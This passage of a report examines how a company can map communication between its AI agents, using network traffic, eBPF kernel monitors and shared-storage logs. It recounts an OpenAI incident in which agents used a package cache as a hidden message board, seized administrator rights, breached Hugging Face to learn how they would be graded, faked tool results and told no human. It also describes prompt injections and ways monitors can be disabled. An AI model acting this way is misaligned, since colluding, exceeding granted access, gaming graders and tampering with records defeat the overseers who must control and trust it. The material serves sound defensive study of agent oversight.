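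Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals what a team of agents is doing. They ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis, but give the number of usable runs as 2,838 in one place and 3,970 in another. A classifier identified the kind of task from the timing, size and direction of encrypted packets between the agents and their language model. Its accuracy was up to 90.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With traffic from just one agent, its accuracy was 66.5 per cent when the agents all contacted each other directly and 78 per cent when they worked through a central planner.

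When a classifier was trained on one arrangement of agents and tested on another, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. So the way agents are connected seems to affect their traffic with the model. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares agents that work in sequence, around a central agent or in a full mesh, to find out whether each arrangement produces its own pattern of requests.

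From a reliable pattern of this kind, the insurer might be able to tell that agents meant to work in sequence had started contacting each other freely, though not necessarily which agent had contacted which. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't observe messages between agents or try to infer how the agents were arranged, and all their agents used the same small model on a local server.

Dangol studied real A2A traffic and correctly identified which of nine kinds of task it came from 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. But the method stopped working on workflow shapes missing from its training data, and Policy Lookup's call to Payment creates such a shape.

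It can also be hard to tell whether traffic comes from an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that an agent may have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that doesn't use AI. They tested two rules based only on how programs behaved and what connections they held, and both flagged every twin as an agent. They could tell agents from twins when they knew which service was at the other end. The insurer would therefore learn more from a list of machines that connect to known model providers than from those machines' traffic patterns.

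### Agents that share a program, a provider or an address

Network monitoring works best when each agent has its own address and sends its messages across a network the company controls, but many agents don't. At Eon, for example, monitoring would show the main service calling a language model but not the handoffs inside the service.

Tools on the same machine can be invisible too. Canale and Soulis explain that an agent can start a local MCP server as a separate program and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. If Policy Lookup reached Payment this way, the call to "send_transfer" would not cross the network, and the cell in the insurer's matrix would stay at zero. The cell would also stay at zero if Policy Lookup left the request in a shared folder.

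The insurer may not see messages between agents that run at an outside software provider. If the claims department bought Intake and Policy Lookup from the same supplier, their messages could stay inside the supplier's data centre, and the insurer would see only its employees' connections to the supplier. If Policy Lookup then called a Payment agent at the insurer, the request would arrive from the supplier's address, which identifies the company but not the agent. To identify the agent, the insurer would need a separate credential for each one or the supplier's own log.

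Addresses can also hide agents when several share one. Dangol looked up 1,424 public MCP endpoints and found that 42 per cent (about 600) were behind one provider, Cloudflare, and 75 per cent were behind the three largest. Many unrelated services can share a provider's addresses, so a record of a connection to Cloudflare may not identify the tool or agent behind it. Inside a company, agents behind a shared address appear as one node, as do agents that share a key.

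Monitoring the company's network also misses traffic from laptops connected to other networks, and calls to a language model that runs on the laptop itself. When it does record a connection, it doesn't show which program on the laptop opened it. Monitoring software on the laptop can identify the program, and may also be able to read messages before they are encrypted.

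## Watching the machine an agent runs on

Every agent runs as a program on a machine, and the machine's operating system carries out each file access, program start and network connection the agent requests. A company can record these events without changing the agent's code or sending its calls through a gateway. The record also doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

An agent's log typically lists its reasoning steps, its actions and the results it got back. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that this doesn't show what the programs started by the agent did. If Policy Lookup runs a script and the script contacts Payment, Policy Lookup's log may contain only the script's name and a success code.

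The command that runs can also differ from the one the agent issued, because the software that passes it along can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real use. Claude Code's command tool changed 12 per cent of those that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In 80.7 per cent of the calls with altered backslashes, the wrong action ran and nothing reported an error.

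An agent may be able to edit its own log. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents run with the developer's full privileges, so they can presumably change any file the developer can, including a log in the developer's folder.

### eBPF and its two observation points

The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. To open a file or connect to a server, a program must send the kernel a request, called a *system call*. *eBPF* lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel. The administrator attaches a program to an event, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. Before loading the program, the kernel verifies that it will always finish and won't crash the system. *eBPF Documentation* stresses that this is a safety check and doesn't examine what the program is for.

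System calls are one place to attach monitoring programs. The calls show which files an agent opened, which programs it started and which addresses it connected to, but not why it did so.

The other place to watch is the encryption library. An agent usually reaches its language model over an encrypted connection. To send a message, it passes readable text to a library function, often SSL_write, which encrypts it. Another function, SSL_read, returns the reply as readable text. An eBPF program attached to these two functions can copy the text without breaking the encryption.

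*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that eBPF programs run apart from the agent's process, which makes them harder for a compromised agent to tamper with. But an agent with full administrator rights could probably switch the monitor off. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, assume that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel.

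eBPF programs react to events, so they can record a program that runs for only a few milliseconds, which a monitor that takes periodic snapshots often misses. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a snapshot collector that also works on Windows and macOS, where eBPF tools are scarcer. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it caught 13 of 30 test programs that ran for about 263 milliseconds, and none of 30 that ran for about 16 milliseconds. Dividing running time by the interval between snapshots, as for the hourly scans, gives similar expected rates of 53 and 3 per cent. The collector also made the three test jobs take 62 to 409 per cent longer, although the largest increase was for a job that normally finished in under a tenth of a second.

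### How AgentSight matches words to actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two observation points. One eBPF program copies the agent's messages to and from its model, and another records system calls. A filter in the kernel follows every program the agent starts, directly or through other programs, and discards events from everything else on the machine. A program outside the kernel then reassembles replies that arrived in pieces and looks for the actions each reply caused.

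It uses three signals. The action should come from the agent's process or one of its descendants. It should follow the model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A file name, web address or command in the reply should also appear in the system call. Suppose Policy Lookup's model replies with a command to send claim 5521 to payment.internal. If a program that Policy Lookup started connects to that address 200 milliseconds later, all three signals are present.

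AgentSight then gives the matched events to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. *AgentSpy* instead applies fixed rules to system calls, so the same record always produces the same result.

Zheng and colleagues describe three cases. In one, they asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model judged the actions inconsistent with the agent's task. In another, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop.

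The remaining case involved six Claude Code sub-agents developing software together, which produced 3,153 events after matching. The frontend and test sub-agents sometimes had to wait, partly because agents competed for locked files and retried. A record of messages alone could miss this, since one agent can block another without sending it anything. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles would save time and tokens, but they didn't test this. They also don't explain how they told the six agents apart or list which ones affected which. The case is good evidence that system events can reveal interference between agents, but it provides little evidence on whether they can produce an accurate communication graph.

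Sub-agents that share a process are hard to tell apart by watching the machine. Suppose ten sub-agents in one process each start a command every five seconds. On average, the other nine start 0.9 commands in any 500-millisecond window, so neither the process nor the timing identifies the right sub-agent. The command's arguments may not help either if several sub-agents run the same test command.

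Wong and Chen's program connects an action to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. In controlled tests, it made no connection when several processes fitted, while a rule that picked the nearest one drew false connections. But when the researchers removed the true process from the record and left a similar one, the program connected the action to the wrong process. A gap in the record could therefore lead the insurer to blame a transfer on an agent that had nothing to do with it.

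### How AgentLoupe carries a label through the machine

AgentSight can also fail to link an action to an agent when the action happens much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a malicious script and add it to cron, the Linux scheduler, which runs it an hour later. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter excludes it, and an hour is far outside the matching window.

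AgentLoupe doesn't try to match events afterwards. It gives each new prompt a number, the *chain identifier*, and the kernel carries the number from one action to the next:

1. An eBPF program attached to the encryption library recognises a prompt by its keywords and assigns a new number to the thread (a strand of work within a program) that sent it.
2. Any program that this thread starts inherits the number.
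3. When a numbered program writes to a file, the kernel stores the number with that file. A program that later opens or runs the file picks the number up.
4. A network connection stores the sender's number in the same way, and the receiving program picks it up.

All records that follow from one prompt share a number, so an analyst can find them with a single search. The method resembles passing a trace identifier between programs, except that the programs don't have to cooperate.

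If numbers spread without limit, one widely used file could soon connect everything on the machine. AgentLoupe therefore assigns a new number whenever an independent prompt arrives. Suppose Policy Lookup writes a file under number 41, and Fraud Check opens it and then receives a new prompt. Fraud Check's work gets number 42, and AgentLoupe records 41 as related. That record is useful for a communication graph because it connects the two agents' work without merging it. AgentLoupe also stops older numbers from replacing newer ones and blocks numbers from other sessions, but logs the transfers it blocks.

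The kernel puts tight limits on this monitoring. An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, its working memory, so AgentLoupe scans messages in a separate buffer and leaves decompression and reassembly to an ordinary program. It also captures only about 128 KiB of each record from the encryption library. That is roughly 32,000 tokens at four characters a token, and an agent that resends a long conversation with every request could exceed it. AgentLoupe marks such a record as incomplete but can still assign a number, because the keywords in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats come near the start.

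Bao and colleagues staged two attacks. In the cron attack, AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the original prompt to the script, the delayed run and the resulting network connection. In the other, one session hid a command in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later, independent session, given an ordinary request, read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, which had in effect carried a message from one to the other.

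Bao and colleagues argue that earlier tools can't link what cron does later to the prompt that caused it. Application tracing records the prompt but not cron's later actions, and ordinary system monitors record cron but not the prompt. Older research systems that track files and processes could connect cron to the agent, but they would treat the whole session as one item and so couldn't identify the prompt. Bao and colleagues base their argument about AgentSight on its design, and leave a side-by-side test on such attacks to future work. Cui and colleagues likewise found no mechanism in the AgentSight paper for following a file to a later, independent reader.

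They also call AgentLoupe's associations definitive, which goes further than their evidence. They haven't measured how often a number spreads to unrelated work or fails to reach related work. Two staged attacks show the mechanism can work, but the insurer would also want to know how many false links to expect in an ordinary week.

### What the monitoring costs

Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code took with monitoring on. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own machine, which is a useful check on the earlier result.

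| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The averages for AgentSight match partly by luck, since the results for each task differ and one team ran each task only three times and the other only five. An overhead of a few per cent still looks about right. AgentSight's documentation calls the figure processor overhead, but Zheng and colleagues measured elapsed time.

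Carrying the numbers accounts for much of AgentLoupe's overhead. Compiling took 7.7 per cent longer than with no monitoring when this feature was on, and 0.1 per cent less time when it was off, a difference that must be noise. The feature added more overhead to compiling than to either of the other tasks, although Bao and colleagues write that compiling keeps this overhead to a minimum. Compiling opens many files and starts many programs, so agents that do the same would probably slow down most.

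### Links the operating system can reveal

MCPSpy, an open-source tool by Alex Ilgayev, detects the local MCP calls that network monitoring misses. It uses eBPF to record what local programs write and read, pairs each write with the matching read, and logs the sending process, the receiving process and the tool's name.

The insurer would still need to know which process belonged to which agent. In MCPSpy's example, the sender and the receiver are both called "python" and differ only in their process numbers. MCPSpy also misses messages larger than 16 KB and messages that a program splits across several reads or writes. Its sample record for MCP calls over the web identifies neither the sender nor the receiver.

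OpenTelemetry has a broader eBPF tool, which recently reached its first stable version. It records MCP calls, calls to several model providers and connections between services without code changes. Its graphs also need checking. OpenTelemetry warns that when the tool can't identify a service, the graph may label the destination just "outgoing" or show one service under two names.

Operating-system records can also connect agents that never contact each other directly. In a test of Agent-Warden by Cui and colleagues, an agent started a script that wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring program later read the file. The agent's application trace ended before the other program read the file, but Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole path. It did this in all 30 runs with each of its two methods for storing labels, on each of two kinds of machine, and slowed a synthetic workload by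 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. It doesn't yet follow data through pipes, network connections or shared memory, and its file labels can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

Agents that share a process are harder to separate. When Wong and Chen recorded a group chat between agents built with the AutoGen framework, all three references from agents to processes pointed to the same one, so system calls alone would have shown one program. Reading requests at the encryption library might help, because each agent's request to its model usually contains that agent's instructions. At Eon, for example, when the root agent passes a question to a specialist by function call, the question should appear soon afterwards in the specialist's request to the model. An analyst could infer the handoff from that text, though none of these studies measured how reliably.

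### Where the record stops

All of this requires control of the machine. The eBPF tools need Linux and administrator rights or similar privileges, which rules out most employees' laptops. Some agents also have a built-in encryption library, so the monitor has to find the right functions inside the agent's own program. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* documentation, AgentSight does this for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but can't capture the coding tool Cursor through eBPF. It reads Cursor's own session files instead, so it loses the advantage of being independent of the tool it monitors.

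If Policy Lookup and Payment run on different machines, each machine records one end of the connection, and someone has to match the two records by address and time. AgentLoupe stores its numbers in one machine's kernel, and Bao and colleagues don't describe a way to send them to another machine.

Like network monitoring, this method cannot cover an outside provider's machines. Wong and Chen note this limit for hosted models and remote MCP servers.

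On machines the insurer does control, monitoring at the encryption library can collect too much. Whatever an agent sends to its model can end up in the monitoring database, including customers' medical details, source code and passwords. eunomia-bpf tells users to treat AgentSight's logs and databases as sensitive. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also pass captured events to a second model for checking. If an outside provider runs that model, the insurer sends the data out of the company again.

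The insurer could record only system calls, as Agent-Warden does, without monitoring the encryption library. It would still learn that Policy Lookup connected to Payment, or that both opened the same file, provided they ran as separate processes. But it would not see the prompt that led to the connection, so it could not separate tasks the way AgentLoupe does.

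## Communication through shared storage

Agents can pass messages through a shared store without using A2A, MCP or any other protocol, even if its owner set it up for something else. Suppose the insurer keeps a shared folder for documents on open claims. At 11:22 Policy Lookup saves a note there saying "5521 is covered, please pay". Payment checks the folder every ten minutes for new invoices, finds the note at 11:30 and makes the transfer.

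Policy Lookup's trace ends with a saved file, and Payment's starts with a routine check of the folder. The traces have different identifiers because neither agent called the other. If the folder is on a local disk, the gateway has no record of either step. If the agents reach the folder through a tool, the gateway logs a call from each agent to the file server, but none from Policy Lookup to Payment. An operating-system monitor could connect the two agents through the file, as AgentLoupe did in its staged attack, but only if both run on a machine it covers.

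Access rights at least show which links a store permits. If W(s) is the set of agents that can write to store s, and R(s) is the set that can read it, then

a can pass messages to b if a is in W(s) and b is in R(s), for at least one store s.

A folder that all five of the insurer's agents can read and write allows all 20 possible one-way links between them, regardless of what the gateway blocks. If only Intake can write to the folder, it allows four links, one from Intake to each of the other agents.

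### A package cache that became a message board

The best-documented case took place at OpenAI between May and July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of how the agents communicated and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

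OpenAI trains and tests models in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. Agents in a sandbox may still need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a product that stores software packages and supplies them on request. Many agents used the same credential to reach it. Artifactory didn't keep their activity separate, so an agent could notice what others requested. The permissions an agent needed to install a package also let it save its own data there.

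On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they had it. The next day, other agents found notes of this kind, and over time added their own. OpenAI later found similar cases in its training records. Typically, an agent had saved something for its own use, and another agent found it and concluded it could use the same place to collaborate. At this stage, the agents were using only access that OpenAI had given them.

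By the end of June some agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory, and on 4 July the volume of their activity brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, and many ran for days. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before.

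On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory, this time with messages in folder names instead of files. Three hours after the first request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents used the board to assign each other work and share credentials they had found online. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code in 41 worker programs on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most wanted to learn how OpenAI would grade their answers, because they believed a grader would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

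### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The outage on 4 July led OpenAI to open a security incident, but some of its staff had already come across the message board twice.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | Neither account describes a response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
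| 4–5 July | Artifactory went down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

The alerts were for scanning, an outage and unusual account activity. Neither account describes an alarm that went off because agents were exchanging messages.

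The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had correctly identified the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision. Eight days later, the leaders of the response to the outage didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They dealt with the problem they could see, an intruder with administrator rights. Their team closed the route to those rights, removed the shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board was cleared as a side effect. Because the leaders didn't know about the board, they had no reason to check whether it would come back.

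The change from files to folder names probably also made the new board harder to recognise. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. Hugging Face's records therefore helped OpenAI identify its own agents.

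IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the response. That emphasis fits the alert in June but fits the period from 8 to 19 July less well, because there seems to have been no alert to respond to for nearly eleven days.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none of them did.

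OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the activity on 25 July and paused part of its training of newer models. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

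### Putting the messages back together

One of Wijk and colleagues' two main sources was a copy OpenAI made on 20 July of the part of Artifactory that held the main board. It contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, which put the messages at the top of a listing. This shared prefix narrowed the search to 1,200,597 entries.

Most of these weren't separate messages. Agents had cut files into pieces to fit them on the board, and 1,048,169 entries (87 per cent) were pieces of just 5,855 files. That is an average of 179 entries per file, so a traffic matrix that counted each write as a message would have exaggerated some links enormously. The investigators sorted the traffic from 7 to 13 July as follows:

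| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

Mapping which agents communicated through the shared storage required knowing who wrote each message. The agents had chosen their own names, and anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages. Credentials did little to identify authors, because many agents had shared one before the rebuild, and afterwards agents could create folders without logging in.

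So the investigators used their other source, the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. A language model looked for a message's author by searching the transcripts for the action that had created the message.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched for the board's location in Artifactory and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Together, the two sets covered a little over 90 per cent. Many agents on the board had left no obvious sign of an attack, so a company that wants to find every user of a channel should search its transcripts for the channel's location.

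To estimate what was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For another six, they found the likely agent but not the action. The remaining message had no identifiable author. They conclude that agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity. A sample of 100 is also compatible with a figure close to 95 per cent, but either result would be impressive for a system with no reliable names.

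The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators found the steps where an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 50 and 10:10 at step 70, they estimated 10:05 for step 60. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The largest error was about nine hours, and errors are probably larger where an agent seldom saw the time.

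All this took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, plus work on the report elsewhere. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. The totals for messages and files are therefore more reliable than the findings about the motives of the agents in the incident, which depend heavily on the model's judgement.

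A company could avoid much of this work if its store recorded the time and a verified agent name with every entry. Finding the author of a message would then take one database query.

### What the investigators could not recover

The outside investigators saw no messages from the first message board. Their agreed period began on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July, which is close to what they actually covered. The earlier messages may still exist, because OpenAI says it preserved the old storage and gives exact times for some entries from May and June.

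The agents also exchanged messages in parts of Artifactory outside the main board, and passed files through outside services, including Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but didn't investigate it carefully. There is no comparable estimate for the outside services.

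Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because a sandbox restarted and lost the recent history. An unknown share of them seem to end too early. In the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking tool results in at least 96 transcripts (about 7 per cent). The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would be harder to find. Agents tried to edit and delete messages on the board too. The investigators saw no successful attempt, but they can't rule one out, because agents had administrator rights on Artifactory before OpenAI made its copy.

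### How far a laboratory resembles a company

OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour an "outlier scenario", and the circumstances were unusual. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI had asked them to break into software and had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents would have. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the board, so the impossible tasks were evidently a major cause of the behaviour. Even so, no more than 6 per cent of the agents took part, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The insurer's agents, by contrast, have jobs they can finish and can't spend three days on a claim.

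The note of 12 May was a request for a missing file and had nothing to do with hacking. Agents at ordinary companies must come across missing files and broken links all the time. The note depended only on a store that many agents could reach with the same credential, not on a security flaw. Shared keys were also common in Gravitee's survey.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, used the board alongside the research model. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack and, like the research model, ran with reduced safeguards. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The investigators add that such boards also appear in reports of incidents with other companies' agents.

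OpenAI found that agents in this test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that an ordinary company is much less likely to see an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the comparison didn't measure how often agents leave each other notes, so it provides little reassurance about unrecorded messages.

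The request for a missing file should therefore be more useful to the insurer than the attack. The insurer should expect that an agent will occasionally leave a note that no designer planned, and that another agent may act on it, as happened with the empty contact list in the AI Village. Neither account measures how common this is in ordinary companies.

The difference between research and ordinary use may also matter in law, because the EU's AI Act exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. Anthropic had disclosed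 that its model Claude attacked three organisations during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, these incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research despite the exemption, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this.

### What a company can do about its own stores

A company can start by listing every store that more than one agent can reach, including caches, ticket systems and log folders that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. For each store it needs to know which agents can write and which can read. If w agents can write, r can read and c can do both, the store permits wr − c links. The insurer's list might look like this:

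| Store | Agents that can write | Agents that can read | Links permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims folder | All five | All five | 20 |
| Ticket system | Intake, Policy Lookup, Fraud Check | The same three and Payment | 9 |
| Payment queue | Fraud Check | Payment | 1 |
| Company books | Payment, Reporting | Reporting | 1 |

The list shows that Policy Lookup can reach Payment through both the claims folder and the ticket system, so closing only one would leave them connected. The insurer could remove Payment's access to the tickets and let only Intake write to the folder. Policy Lookup could then reach Payment through these stores only if another agent passed the message on.

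Separating stores by team or task reduces the links further. Fifty agents sharing one folder have 2,450 possible links, while five folders with ten agents each allow 450 in total. The drawback is some duplication, since five package caches may each keep a copy of the same package.

Making a cache read-only may not stop agents from communicating through it. The cache can keep a record of what agents request, and if other agents can see that record, a request can carry a message. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its sandboxes after the incident and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that its agents share.

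For the stores that remain, the log should record which agent made each read and write. This requires giving each agent its own credential and blocking access without a login. The log should also record new folders, renames and folder listings. At OpenAI, a log that recorded only when files were opened could have missed messages in folder names, because an agent could read them by listing the folder without opening a file.

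Listings make a message's readers hard to identify. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the board's top folder was 14 MB, and any agent that requested it received every message name at once. The log would show that the agent could have read a particular message, but not whether it had paid attention to it. The insurer should keep this log on a separate system that an agent can't reach if it gains control of the store.

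Unusual volume is a useful but late sign that agents are communicating through a store. The second board's 1,188 messages in three hours would stand out in a store that agents normally use for downloads. The note of 12 May was one small file, which no sensible volume threshold would have caught.

A better early signal is the first time an agent writes to a store that it should only read. According to OpenAI, agents wrote their first file to its Artifactory on 20 April, 22 days before the first note and 82 days before agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. An alert on that file would have left plenty of time to act, if someone had followed it up. The alert rule has to ignore the copies that a cache makes automatically when an agent requests a package, or it will produce many false alarms.

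The insurer also has to decide who receives the alert. If an alert about Policy Lookup's note goes to the team that runs the file server, they will find a short text file saved by an agent with permission to save it. Someone who knows that Policy Lookup shouldn't be giving instructions to Payment would see the problem. OpenAI's revised response plan makes unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, even when nothing has been broken into.

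## Joining the records and finding unusual links

Someone who knows that Policy Lookup shouldn't send instructions to Payment can spot the problem only if both agents appear in the same record. By this stage the insurer might have four records: traces, a gateway log, operating-system events and the claims folder's access log. Each covers part of the communication graph and has its own agent names and clock.

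### One graph from four records

Names cause the most trouble when joining the records, because each log may identify the same agent differently. Copy 3 of Payment might be "invoke_agent Payment" in a trace, a SPIFFE name in the gateway's log, process 4127 in the operating-system events and a service account in the folder's log. The insurer needs a table that maps all four to one identifier for that copy. The table also needs start and end times, because machines reuse process numbers, so process 4127 might be Payment in the morning and Fraud Check in the afternoon.

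Records from two systems may have few fields in common. Soto, in *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, a post for Splunk, traced one group of agents that tested security rules and another that served customers. The security-testing records identified agents by run identifier, function and stage of the work, while the customer-service records used an agent identifier, a machine name, a network address and process numbers. Soto found no widely adopted schema for combining such records for security purposes.

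Clocks are easier to correct. Suppose Fraud Check's machine records sending a request at 10:42:00.0 and getting a reply at 10:42:00.9. Payment's machine records receiving the request at 10:41:57.1 and replying at 10:41:57.8, so Payment appears to have answered before anyone asked. Going by these times, the request took −2.9 seconds and the reply took 3.1. If both messages really took equally long to travel, the gap between the clocks is half the difference between those two figures:

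(−2.9 − 3.1) / 2 = −3.0 seconds.

Payment's clock is an estimated three seconds slow. The two journeys took 0.2 seconds in total, so the estimate can't be off by more than 0.1 seconds. Traces can still be pieced together when a clock is wrong, because each span records its parent. A link through a shared folder depends more on accurate clocks, because the insurer has to know that one agent wrote the file before the other read it.

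The insurer then has to merge duplicates. A single call from Fraud Check to Payment can produce a span from each agent, a gateway entry and several network connections. Entries with the same trace and span identifiers are safe to merge. For the rest, the insurer can match sender, receiver and time, at the risk of merging two separate calls. If Fraud Check makes 310 calls over an eight-hour day, about 1 per cent of them will have another call within the next second. A wrong merge lowers the count but keeps the link, unlike a wrong agent name, which can remove the link.

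For each link, the insurer should keep a separate count from each source and the times of first and last use. Three rows might look like this at the end of a day:

| Link | Traces | Gateway | Folder log | First use | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake to Fraud Check | 400 | 400 | 0 | 2 March | Today, 16:58 |
| Payment to Reporting | 0 | 311 | 0 | 2 March | Today, 16:41 |
| Policy Lookup to Payment | 0 | 0 | 1 | Today, 11:30 | Today, 11:30 |

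Adding up the top row would give 800 requests when Intake made only 400.

### When the records disagree

The zeros in this table are worth checking. Kovrr argues that disagreements between records are more informative than any single record. For example, an agent may report an action that the target system never logged, or a target may log a call that no agent reported. Kovrr sells software that joins such records and offers no measurements, but the argument makes sense. An agent that hides a call, or has no tracing for it, usually can't remove it from another system's log.

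Suppose the bank lists 312 transfers for the day and Payment's traces contain 311. A person may have made the extra transfer using Payment's credential, an unregistered copy of Payment may have made it, or Payment may have made it and the span was lost. The insurer can't tell which from the bank's record, but the mismatch is a reason to investigate, and the record includes the transfer's time and amount.

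The traces lack all 311 calls between Payment and Reporting, but this is probably less serious than a single missing call. When one record lacks every call on a link, the likely cause is software that the tracing library doesn't cover. That explanation fits less well when only one call is missing.

In the opposite case, Payment reports a transfer that the bank never received. The model may have invented the result, or the bank may have refused the request. Someone may also have tampered with the agent's record, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did with some of their transcripts.

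These comparisons need complete records on both sides. If the insurer keeps only a tenth of its traces, about nine in ten of the bank's transfers will seem to have no agent behind them.

### Estimating the links that no record contains

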